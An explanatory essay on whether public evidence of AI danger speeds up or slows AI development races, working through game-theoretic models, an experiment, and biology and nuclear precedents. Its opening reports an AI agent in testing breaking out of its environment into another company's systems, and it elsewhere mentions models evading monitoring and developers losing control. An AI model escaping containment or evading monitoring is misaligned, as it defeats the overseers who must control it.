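# When public evidence of AI danger speeds up development races instead of slowing them

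## Races with a shared danger, and what public evidence changes

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* traces that autumn's argument over AI safety to the incident. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But on 17 September Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks, as The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reports.

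A development race is a contest in which developers or states gain by reaching a capability before their rivals. Much of the writing on AI races concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. The competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and the governments behind them, chiefly those of the United States and China. The first-mover advantage is what the winner gains over the runner-up, which might be influence over technical standards, early access to new markets or military superiority.

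The same technology could do great harm. One danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the system is powerful enough, the result could be a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms both the winner and the loser of the race, whoever causes it. Ordinary commercial races do not carry this shared danger. If a company rushes out a faulty drug, it loses its own investment, and its rival may profit. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, also classify other dangers as shared catastrophes, including conflict between great powers and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

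Several arguments suggest that evidence of a shared danger can make competitors hurry, although it should also make them more careful because they all stand to lose. Nearly all of these arguments depend on the evidence being public.

### Public and private signals

Public evidence of danger is an incident, test result or expert statement about AI risk that every competitor can see and knows the others have seen. In the limiting case, it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

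Suppose a developer finds in an internal test that its newest model can evade monitoring. It now considers that model, and perhaps everyone's models, more dangerous, but it has no reason to expect its rival to behave differently next month. Publishing the same result would also change what each developer expects the other to do. The first developer would have to consider how its rival will interpret the result and what the rival now expects it to do.

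Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how large this second effect can be. In their model, each person wants to choose an action that suits the true state of the world and is also close to what the others choose. If r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others, the best action is (1−r) times one's estimate of the true state plus r times one's estimate of the average action. Everyone sees the same public signal, with precision α, and each person also has a private signal, with precision β (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). Someone who cared only about suiting the true state would give the public signal a weight of α/(α+β). In equilibrium, people give it a larger weight, α/(α+β(1−r)). With equally precise signals and r = 0.5, the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The extra weight is rational because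 the public signal is a better guide than the private one to what everyone else will do.

Errors in a public signal therefore do more damage than errors in a private one. Morris and Shin give the example of flawed British earnings data, which some blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. They also find that better public information can leave people worse off, and that this is more likely when people have better private information. Frontier developers have a good deal of private information. Xu remarked that perhaps only the American companies know how advanced their models are.

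The model fits an AI race only loosely, because a developer would rather outpace its rival than match it. But a developer's best pace still depends on its rival's, so it can learn from a public warning about both AI and its rival's likely pace. The mathematics doesn't determine whether people will expect one another to respond with restraint or haste.

### Who gets what

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the payoffs of a race with a shared danger. Two sides compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine how each of them fares:

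- V is the value of winning.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each side.
- π is the chance that the deployed system is safe.
- S is the loser's share of V.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.

The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

Suppose V = 100, D = 500, π = 0.9, S = 0 and I = 10. These are illustrative round numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. The leader's expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 − 10 = 30. The follower's is 0 − 0.1 × 500 = −50, because it bears the one-in-ten chance of disaster although it did nothing and gains no prize. The two payoffs sum to −20, so a deployment that benefits the leader is a loss for the pair.

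A developer's payoff from deploying first is 30, but how much it gains by doing so depends on the alternative. If it could be sure that nobody would deploy otherwise, and that outcome is worth zero to it, it gains 30. If it expects its rival to deploy, which would leave it with −50, it gains 80. The term (1−π)D appears in both payoffs, so Tan concludes that a worse disaster need not deter either side from racing.

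Setting S = 0 is a strong assumption. Tan defends it by arguing that the first holder of a safe AGI would dominate the other side in every domain. President Trump expressed the same idea when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Abraham and colleagues are less sure. Their runner-up gains something from adopting the winner's technology, and they allow that latecomers might even do better by learning from the first mover. If S rises to 0.3, the leader's payoff in the example falls to 3 and the follower's improves to −23. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to 26, which removes most of the urgency.

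### The beliefs a warning can change

An incident at one company changes what people believe about V, D and π, but not the true values for everyone else. A warning can change beliefs about how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is, how valuable or how near the prize is, what the rival will do, and when rules will arrive. The first three appear in the formulas, and the table changes one base-case number at a time.

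| Belief after the warning | Leader | Follower | Leader minus follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | −50 | 80 |
| Disaster would be worse (D = 800) | 0 | −80 | 80 |
| Disaster is likelier (π = 0.8) | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| Prize is larger (V = 200) | 120 | −50 | 170 |
| Prize is smaller (V = 50) | −15 | −50 | 35 |

A developer that comes to think a disaster would be worse than it had thought no longer gains anything by deploying if its rival would otherwise wait. If the rival would otherwise deploy first, deploying still looks exactly as good as before compared with being the follower. So this belief favours restraint in a developer that trusts its rival to wait, but does little to restrain one that does not.

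A higher probability of disaster does more to weaken the incentive to race, because an unsafe system also fails to deliver the prize. The effect depends on whose systems the evidence is about. Some results apply to all advanced AI, while others look like one company's carelessness. A competitor that reads an incident that way may conclude that the world would be safer if it built advanced AI first.

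Public evidence of danger can make the prize for winning the race seem larger or smaller. An agent that escapes a test environment and enters another company's systems shows both a dangerous failing and considerable skill, and observers may focus on either. The skill also suggests that the prize is near, which makes a lead of a few months more valuable. But Abraham and colleagues point out that minor accidents might provoke a public backlash that stalls development and so shrinks the first-mover advantage.

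A developer's estimate of what its rival will do can be enough to change its decision. In the row with π = 0.8, deploying is worth −30, while waiting is worth zero if the rival also waits and −100 if the rival deploys. The developer does better by waiting if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is below 30 percent. At 20 percent, it expects −20 from waiting, so it waits. At 40 percent, it expects −40 from waiting, so it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A private test result could bring a developer to this row without changing its estimate of the rival, whereas a public result changes both π and that estimate. The estimate falls, making waiting safer, if the developer thinks its rival is frightened, and rises if it thinks the rival will now rush.

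Abraham and colleagues also warn that two countries may draw different conclusions from the same information, as happened in the autumn of 2026. Both governments knew that American executives had called AI dangerous, and Beijing responded publicly that this was "fearmongering". The executives' statements were common knowledge without making the danger itself common knowledge.

An expected rule can lead developers to hurry or to relax before it takes effect. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections, together with public worry about AI, made safety legislation in the United States more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by then asking Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days. A developer that expects such a rule has a reason to finish its training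 run before the rule takes effect. It also has a reason to relax, since the rule would hold back its American competitors as well. Which reason is stronger depends on how far off the rule is and on whether it applies to the rival the developer most fears, which for an American company may be a Chinese one.

### What counts as speeding up

In these arguments, a developer accelerates when it goes faster than it would have gone without the evidence. Nobody observes what would have happened without the evidence, so acceleration is easy to claim but hard to show. Suppose a company planned to start a large training run in twelve months. It has accelerated if a warning causes it to start in ten, but not if it starts on schedule, even if its models improve faster that year than the year before.

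Tan observes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about the dangers of AI, and finds this consistent with the model. But the warnings may have had no effect, since cheaper computing or new investment could also have sped up the race.

A refusal to slow down is even weaker evidence of acceleration. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, as saying "Development is paramount." Gao was arguing against slowing down, which is compatible with continuing at the same speed. Xu did call for more speed, but his remark does not establish that any Chinese developer then moved faster.

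It also matters what is speeding up. The pace of capability is how quickly a developer's systems become able to do new things. Spending covers chips, data centres and staff. Safety effort is the work of making systems reliable and containing them when they fail. Abraham and colleagues combine pace and safety effort in one choice, because their "accelerated" strategy is faster and gives less priority to reducing risk. That simplifies the game, but a company can raise its pace and its safety effort together, or slow its pace while spending more.

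Tan's formula for safety helps to distinguish them. The chance that a system is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the rate of learning from that research. In the main model λ is fixed, so a developer can make its system safer only by waiting. Tan acknowledges that in practice λ could rise with investment in safety. Reaching π = 0.9 requires λτ to be about 2.3, which takes 2.3 years at a learning rate of 1 per year and about 14 months at a rate of 2. A developer that doubled its learning rate out of fear could therefore deploy sooner than it had planned, with a system just as safe. Observers would call this reckless or cautious depending on whether they watched only its release dates or only its safety work.

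Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 is a real case in which the measures diverged. By the company's own account, reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it delayed the pretraining of its next flagship model (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work. It was also moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller-scale research continued, and the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, which gave it far more money for future development. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which leaves open how much of it, if any, was a response to public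 evidence.

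## The case that evidence of danger slows a race

A developer races because it wants what the winner gets. If it learns from public evidence that winning would probably lead to disaster, it should want to win less and put less effort into winning. This applies even if competitors don't care about humanity or each other. A government that wants only to survive has a reason to slow down once it believes that it would lose control of the system it is building.

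Because the evidence is public, each side can also see that its rival has the same new reason for restraint. If each was racing mainly because it expected the other to, both should now feel less pressure to race. How far this reasoning holds depends on which game the competitors are playing.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to build a powerful AI system or to pause. With probability p, the first system built causes a disaster and each side loses D. Otherwise, the side that finishes first gains W and the other loses W. If both pause, each gets zero. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

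Let W = 100, D = 900 and p = 5 percent. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A builds** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, though both would rather both pause than both build. If B pauses, A gets 50 by building and nothing by pausing. If B builds, A loses 45 by building and 140 by pausing. Reassurance is useless because each side would build even if it were certain the other would pause.

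Now suppose that a public incident convinces both sides that p is 20 percent.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A builds** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

The result is a trust game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. A side that builds alone now loses 100, so neither wants to break a mutual pause. But if B builds, A still does better by building too, losing 180 instead of 260. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

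The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when a side no longer gains by building while its rival pauses. Building alone has an expected payoff of (1−p)W − pD, where p is the probability of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. This turns negative once p exceeds W/(W+D). That threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula because a rival that has paused can't win. So fear of a Chinese or an American victory, however strong, cannot turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

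Many experts put the chance of catastrophe high enough to matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. But these researchers do not decide whether to build, and nobody has measured the ratio of D to W for the people who do. An executive who hopes AI will spare him from ageing may put W far higher than a finance ministry would.

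### Danger that comes from haste

In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI is certain to arrive, and each of two countries chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting AGI first.

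The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by what being first is worth. If c is larger than this, the countries are in a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 20, and each country expects a payoff of 60 if both keep to the baseline. With c = 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 70, so it has a reason to accelerate. With c = 30, it expects only 50 and does better by keeping to the baseline.

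Evidence can slow a race by raising c, which is how much worse a hurried AGI would be than a careful one. Evidence that AGI would be dangerous at any pace lowers all the payoffs equally, so it doesn't change the choice between hurrying and taking care. An accident that investigators trace to skipped tests raises c and so can slow the race. A general argument that nobody can control such systems does not, unless it also persuades governments that AGI need never arrive.

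Alarm also has a limited effect in this model. However large c becomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because the rival's acceleration alone exposes both countries to the full danger. With c = 30, the country expects a payoff of 30 if it accelerates and 10 if it holds back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one. If c rose from 30 to 60 when both countries accelerated, accelerating would yield 0 and holding back would still yield 10. Evidence that each additional racer adds danger would therefore restrain even a country that distrusts its rival.

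Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, collecting returns from lesser AI systems in the meantime. Let n be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In such a round each country earns C if both keep to the baseline, while a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

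((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with c = 10, the bracket equals 10. Restraint must then yield about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone when AGI is unlikely in any one round (n = 0.9), and 10 more when AGI is as likely as not (n = 0.5). With c = 30, the bracket is −10, and restraint can be sustained even if accelerating alone yields up to about 1.1 more per round when n = 0.9, or up to 10 more when n = 0.5. Believing that AGI is close therefore strengthens whichever consideration is already larger, the prize or the danger.

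If countries can also react to each other's earlier actions, the threat of a permanent race can deter a country from abandoning joint restraint. This works best while AGI is distant and countries gain more in the meantime from joint restraint than from a joint race. It also requires that each country can detect the other's acceleration.

### A pause that keeps the prize in reach

Roussel and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant domains. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

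Each of two states either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe from its own system, or races, which improves its chance of being first but carries a 15 percent risk if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe costs both states C, and C can be larger than 1. Whether a state should pause depends on how C compares with two thresholds:

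- If the rival pauses: C > (advantage/0.15) × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1
- If the rival races: C > (0.85 × advantage/0.15) × (e^b − 1) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states play the same way, and b is 0.15 divided by a measure of technological uncertainty.

Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, two outcomes are stable, one where both states pause and one where both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the lagging one races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. For a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale), the formulas give the following ranges of C.

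| Leader's chance of winning if both play alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (even race) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A warning can lead both rivals to pause, neither, or only the leader, depending on how far apart they are. Suppose it convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. In an even race, they can now keep a mutual pause if they trust each other. If one has a 73 percent chance of winning, both still race, because the laggard won't stop and the leader won't let itself be overtaken. If that chance is 88 percent, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races alone.

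A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 in the even race, the lower limit of Trust drops from 1.6 to 0.8 and the upper limit from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty also lowers the limits, to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. So an incident that settles doubts about what AI can do may undo some of the caution it inspires.

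These thresholds are low partly because a state that pauses can still win. If two states in an even race both pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, so pausing is more like slow, perfectly safe development than a ban. In the earlier game, where pausing yields nothing, a 15 percent risk deters a lone builder only if disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, while in this one 1.6 times is enough. The same evidence could therefore persuade governments to slow down even if it would not persuade them to stop.

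Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. These are signs of concern, but the model depends on how large that concern is relative to the value of winning. If the expected value of winning has grown as quickly, the governments are no closer to a pause.

### The decisive prize as a reason to stop

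*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage, governments know this, and each government puts its own survival first. The paper argues that, under these assumptions, racing threatens a government's survival in three ways.

One risk is war. A system that could disarm a nuclear-armed rival would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racer to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The racer might keep its project secret, but projects of this size are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody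 would have time for safety. If the rival can steal the work, the racer's lead will not last, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

The racer could also lose control of its own system, since a system able to overpower the world's armies could overpower its owner's too. A decisive lead probably also requires the system to improve very rapidly, because rivals would otherwise catch up, and that leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that an American victory would preserve American democracy.

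They conclude that the race is a trust game. But in one of their examples, whether the United States builds depends on how much it trusts China. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. A government that wants to survive would build, since 10 percent is less than 20. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, it would wait, even though its own system would be just as dangerous.

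The argument works best against people who expect the prize to be decisive. Someone who expects a large but temporary lead has less reason to fear a pre-emptive strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find it far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and they expect a race to increase the danger of nuclear instability and make safety research less effective. Together, the two papers create a problem for advocates of racing, because the bigger they expect the prize to be, the more danger they should expect too. Someone could still favor racing if they thought the lead would be worth having but too small to start a war.

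Another difficulty is that competitors may race for something they would be better off without. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race once the market passes a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Showing the firms that winning would be bad for them would not stop this race, because they already know it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues look instead to measures that change the firms' incentives, such as mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves in advance.

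### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a related game with paid volunteers, since nobody can run these games on governments. They paired people online, and each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also gave a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

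If a player who had chosen Unsafe won the race, a setback could wipe out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. The main analysis covers 338 people.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but the data did not support it. They added the 10 percent group later, and its difference from the other groups only just reaches statistical significance. The groups also differed in nationality, with 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group coming from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference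 in play is no longer significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk. The experiment therefore offers weak evidence that raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 percent makes players somewhat safer, and no evidence that raising it to 90 percent makes them safer still.

The payoffs may explain why the effect levelled off. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Someone who always played Safe against an always-Unsafe rival could expect 5.4. For players who stick to one choice throughout, Unsafe is better at 10 percent whatever the rival does, while at both 60 and 90 percent the race is a trust game. Raising the risk from 10 to 60 percent therefore changed the kind of game,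 but raising it from 60 to 90 did not. This explanation is tentative, because when Fernández Domingos and Han allow for players who copy their rival's last move, the stable strategies change between 60 and 90 percent, although the volunteers' behaviour did not.

Players seem to have responded more to each other than to the risk. The odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also seemed to make players more reckless, and being ahead more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han found this effect in an exploratory analysis, and it is significant in only one of their two full models. But it agrees with the calculations of Roussel and colleagues, in which the competitor who is behind is harder to restrain.

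In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. A player alarmed by a 90 percent risk could avoid it completely by choosing Safe, whereas a developer that slows down is still exposed to a shared catastrophe caused by its rival. In that respect the volunteers had a better reason for restraint than real developers have, yet most of their choices were Unsafe. On the other hand, some of them might have held back if their haste could have hurt the other player, which the experiment did not test. They also learned the risk from the instructions before they began, so their choices show how people respond to a known level of danger, but not how they would respond to alarming news in the middle of a race.

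### Two precedents in biology

Biologists have held back from some research after publicly raising the alarm about it themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked laboratories everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new genes for toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into a form that could multiply in bacteria. Berg later said that laboratories observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

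These scientists risked little by holding back. The moratorium covered only a few experiments and lasted seven months, and laboratories that observed it could lose credit for a discovery, but not their independence or their business. Cheating offered little reward because biologists gain credit by publishing, and a published result would have revealed the breach. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder in the United States, could also refuse money to anyone who ignored the rules. The warning was easy to believe because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique and had the most to gain from using it, signed the letter.

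The rules came under strain once there was more to win. In 1977 Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that a group at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, had used a DNA carrier before the National Institutes of Health had certified it.

The second alarm concerned mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that keep natural bacteria in check. They called on scientists not to build such bacteria, and on funders not to support it, unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the work.

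Scientists gave up even less by holding back here. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists thought was at least a decade away. Chemists could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so little of the expected benefit depended on building a whole organism. W in the earlier formula was therefore tiny. If a disaster is a loss of 900 and success is a gain of 1, building is no longer worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 0.1 percent. Because so little was given up, the case is weak evidence about whether scientists would give up something valuable that they were about to achieve.

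### When alarm should restrain a race

In both cases the people who had to hold back believed the danger was real, and they had little to lose by waiting. Frontier developers have far more to lose, even from pauses as short as those some of them announced in 2026. A warning about AI will therefore slow a race only if decision-makers believe that the danger is real and that it is large compared with what they would give up.

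They must also expect it to restrain their rival, and how confident they need to be depends on how serious the danger is. In the game with W = 100 and D = 900, a side should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below

1 − (1 − p)W/(pD)

That chance must be below 19 percent when p is 12 percent, just past the switch, below 56 percent when p is 20 percent, and below 89 percent when p is 50 percent. A mild warning therefore helps only rivals that already trust each other, while a severe one can restrain even deeply suspicious rivals. Fear of losing doesn't affect where the switch lies, but it does lower these maximums. If the harm from losing a safe race is 300 instead of 100, the maximum at p = 20 percent falls from 56 percent to 38 percent. Verification, a way to check that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, can supply some of the missing confidence.

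These calculations also assume that p is the same whoever wins. A developer that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's will reject that assumption, and may take the same warning as a reason to finish first.

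## The argument that the most careful developer must build first

A developer may believe that if it stops, someone else will still build advanced AI, and that its own system would be less likely to cause a disaster than a rival's. By that reasoning, stopping would let someone less careful build the first powerful system, and the danger would remain. The worse the possible disaster, the more this matters, so a warning that ought to slow everyone down gives this developer a reason to hurry.

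Katja Grace, an AI researcher, described the argument in order to oppose it in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time. She wrote about people who worry that if they don't rush ahead, someone less responsible will. On this view, if a safer lab paused, a more reckless lab, perhaps in China, could end up deciding everyone's future.

People who hold this view can add that caution takes time, which only a leader can spare. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they see the short lead as a reason for an agreement. A company could instead see it as six months for safety research that only the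 leader has. In Tan's formula for safety, with a learning rate of 1 per year, six extra months would raise a system's chance of being safe from 80 to about 88 percent.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

Tan's model helps to show what a belief in one's own carefulness adds to a race. If the two systems would be equally safe, subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of leading:

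(1 − 2S)πV − I

The expected loss from disaster has dropped out, because both sides bear it whoever deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Tan contrasts the AI race, in which waiting offers no protection, with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In the standoff, waiting is worth about zero, so the whole expected loss from a failed strike counts against striking. The more destructive the war would be, the larger the prize needed to justify starting it.

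Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1−2S)π), whatever the value of D. If I = 10, π = 0.9 and the loser gets nothing (S = 0), this threshold is about 11. But the leader expects a net gain only if V exceeds (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π), which is about 67 when D = 500 and 122 when D = 1,000.

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". In it, a developer would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. A prize of 100 is above the region when D = 500 but inside it when D = 1,000. At D = 1,000, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower 100, so leading is better by 80.

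As D grows, the suicide region widens because more of the races people would run anyway have a negative expected value for the winner. This doesn't mean that a worse disaster speeds up the race. The lower threshold stays at 11, so nobody who was content to follow now wants to lead. The result also depends on the rival being ready to deploy.

### The saviour premium

Severity does speed up the race once a developer thinks that its own system would be safer. Let π_self be the chance that its own system is safe and π_rival the chance that its rival's is. If the loser gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes:

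π_selfV − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the harm the developer expects to prevent by keeping its rival from deploying first.

Suppose V = 100, I = 10, π_self = 0.9 and π_rival = 0.8. When D = 500, the developer expects to gain 30 by leading and lose 100 by following, so the advantage of leading is 130. When D = 1,000, it expects to lose 20 by leading and 200 by following, so the advantage is 180. Doubling the harm gives the developer a stronger motive to lead, even though it now expects a loss from leading. The formula is Tan's, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

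With these chances of safety, the premium exceeds the cost of deploying whenever D is above 100, so the developer would deploy even without a prize. When D = 500 and V = 0, it expects to lose 60 by leading and 100 by following, so it would deploy a system with no value to it, only to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

Tan infers from this that a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, will accelerate the race if each side thinks itself safer than the other. That follows if the warning shot changes only how bad the two sides think a disaster would be. A real incident would probably also change how likely they think a disaster is and whose systems they think are dangerous. The table, also calculated from Tan's formula with illustrative numbers, shows how much difference that makes.

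| Lesson drawn from the warning | π_self | π_rival | D | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 500 | 130 |
| Disaster would be twice as bad | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 180 |
| Both systems are 20 points less safe | 0.7 | 0.6 | 500 | 110 |
| Both systems are twice as likely to fail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 500 | 170 |
| Only the rival's system is less safe | 0.9 | 0.6 | 500 | 230 |
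| Only one's own system is less safe | 0.7 | 0.8 | 500 | 10 |

If both chances of safety fall by the same amount, the motive to lead weakens, because the saviour premium stays at 50 but the developer is less likely to collect the prize. If both systems become twice as likely to fail, the gap between their chances of safety grows from 10 points to 20, and the motive strengthens. The paradox therefore comes from the severity of a disaster and perceived differences in safety. News that disaster is more likely for everyone weakens the motive unless it also widens those differences.

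A developer has the strongest motive to lead after an accident that it blames entirely on its rival. In the last row, the developer instead learns that its own system is the more dangerous one. It then has little reason to lead, and when D = 1,000 it should prefer to lose. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met that description.

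A saviour premium also undermines one of Tan's remedies, which is to share the prize. When two equally safe developers split V evenly, neither gains anything by being first, so neither has a reason to race. With the unequal chances in the base case, leading is still better by 45 after an even split. Almost all of that difference comes from the developer's fear of its rival's system, which sharing the prize doesn't make any safer.

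### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

Physicists reasoned in a similar way about nuclear weapons. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard (Einstein, 1939). Einstein warned that a single bomb of a new type, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He called such bombs conceivable, though much less certain than a nuclear chain reaction. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official belonged to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium.

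Fear of a German bomb was clearly a motive, but the letter did less to bring about the American bomb than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first spent only a few thousand dollars. The large programme came after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be built. The letter was also private, so it couldn't change what Germany expected the Americans to do.

The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first turned out to be mistaken. In 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to build one, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany didn't have a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, then left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. People who join a project to forestall a rival can find other reasons to continue it.

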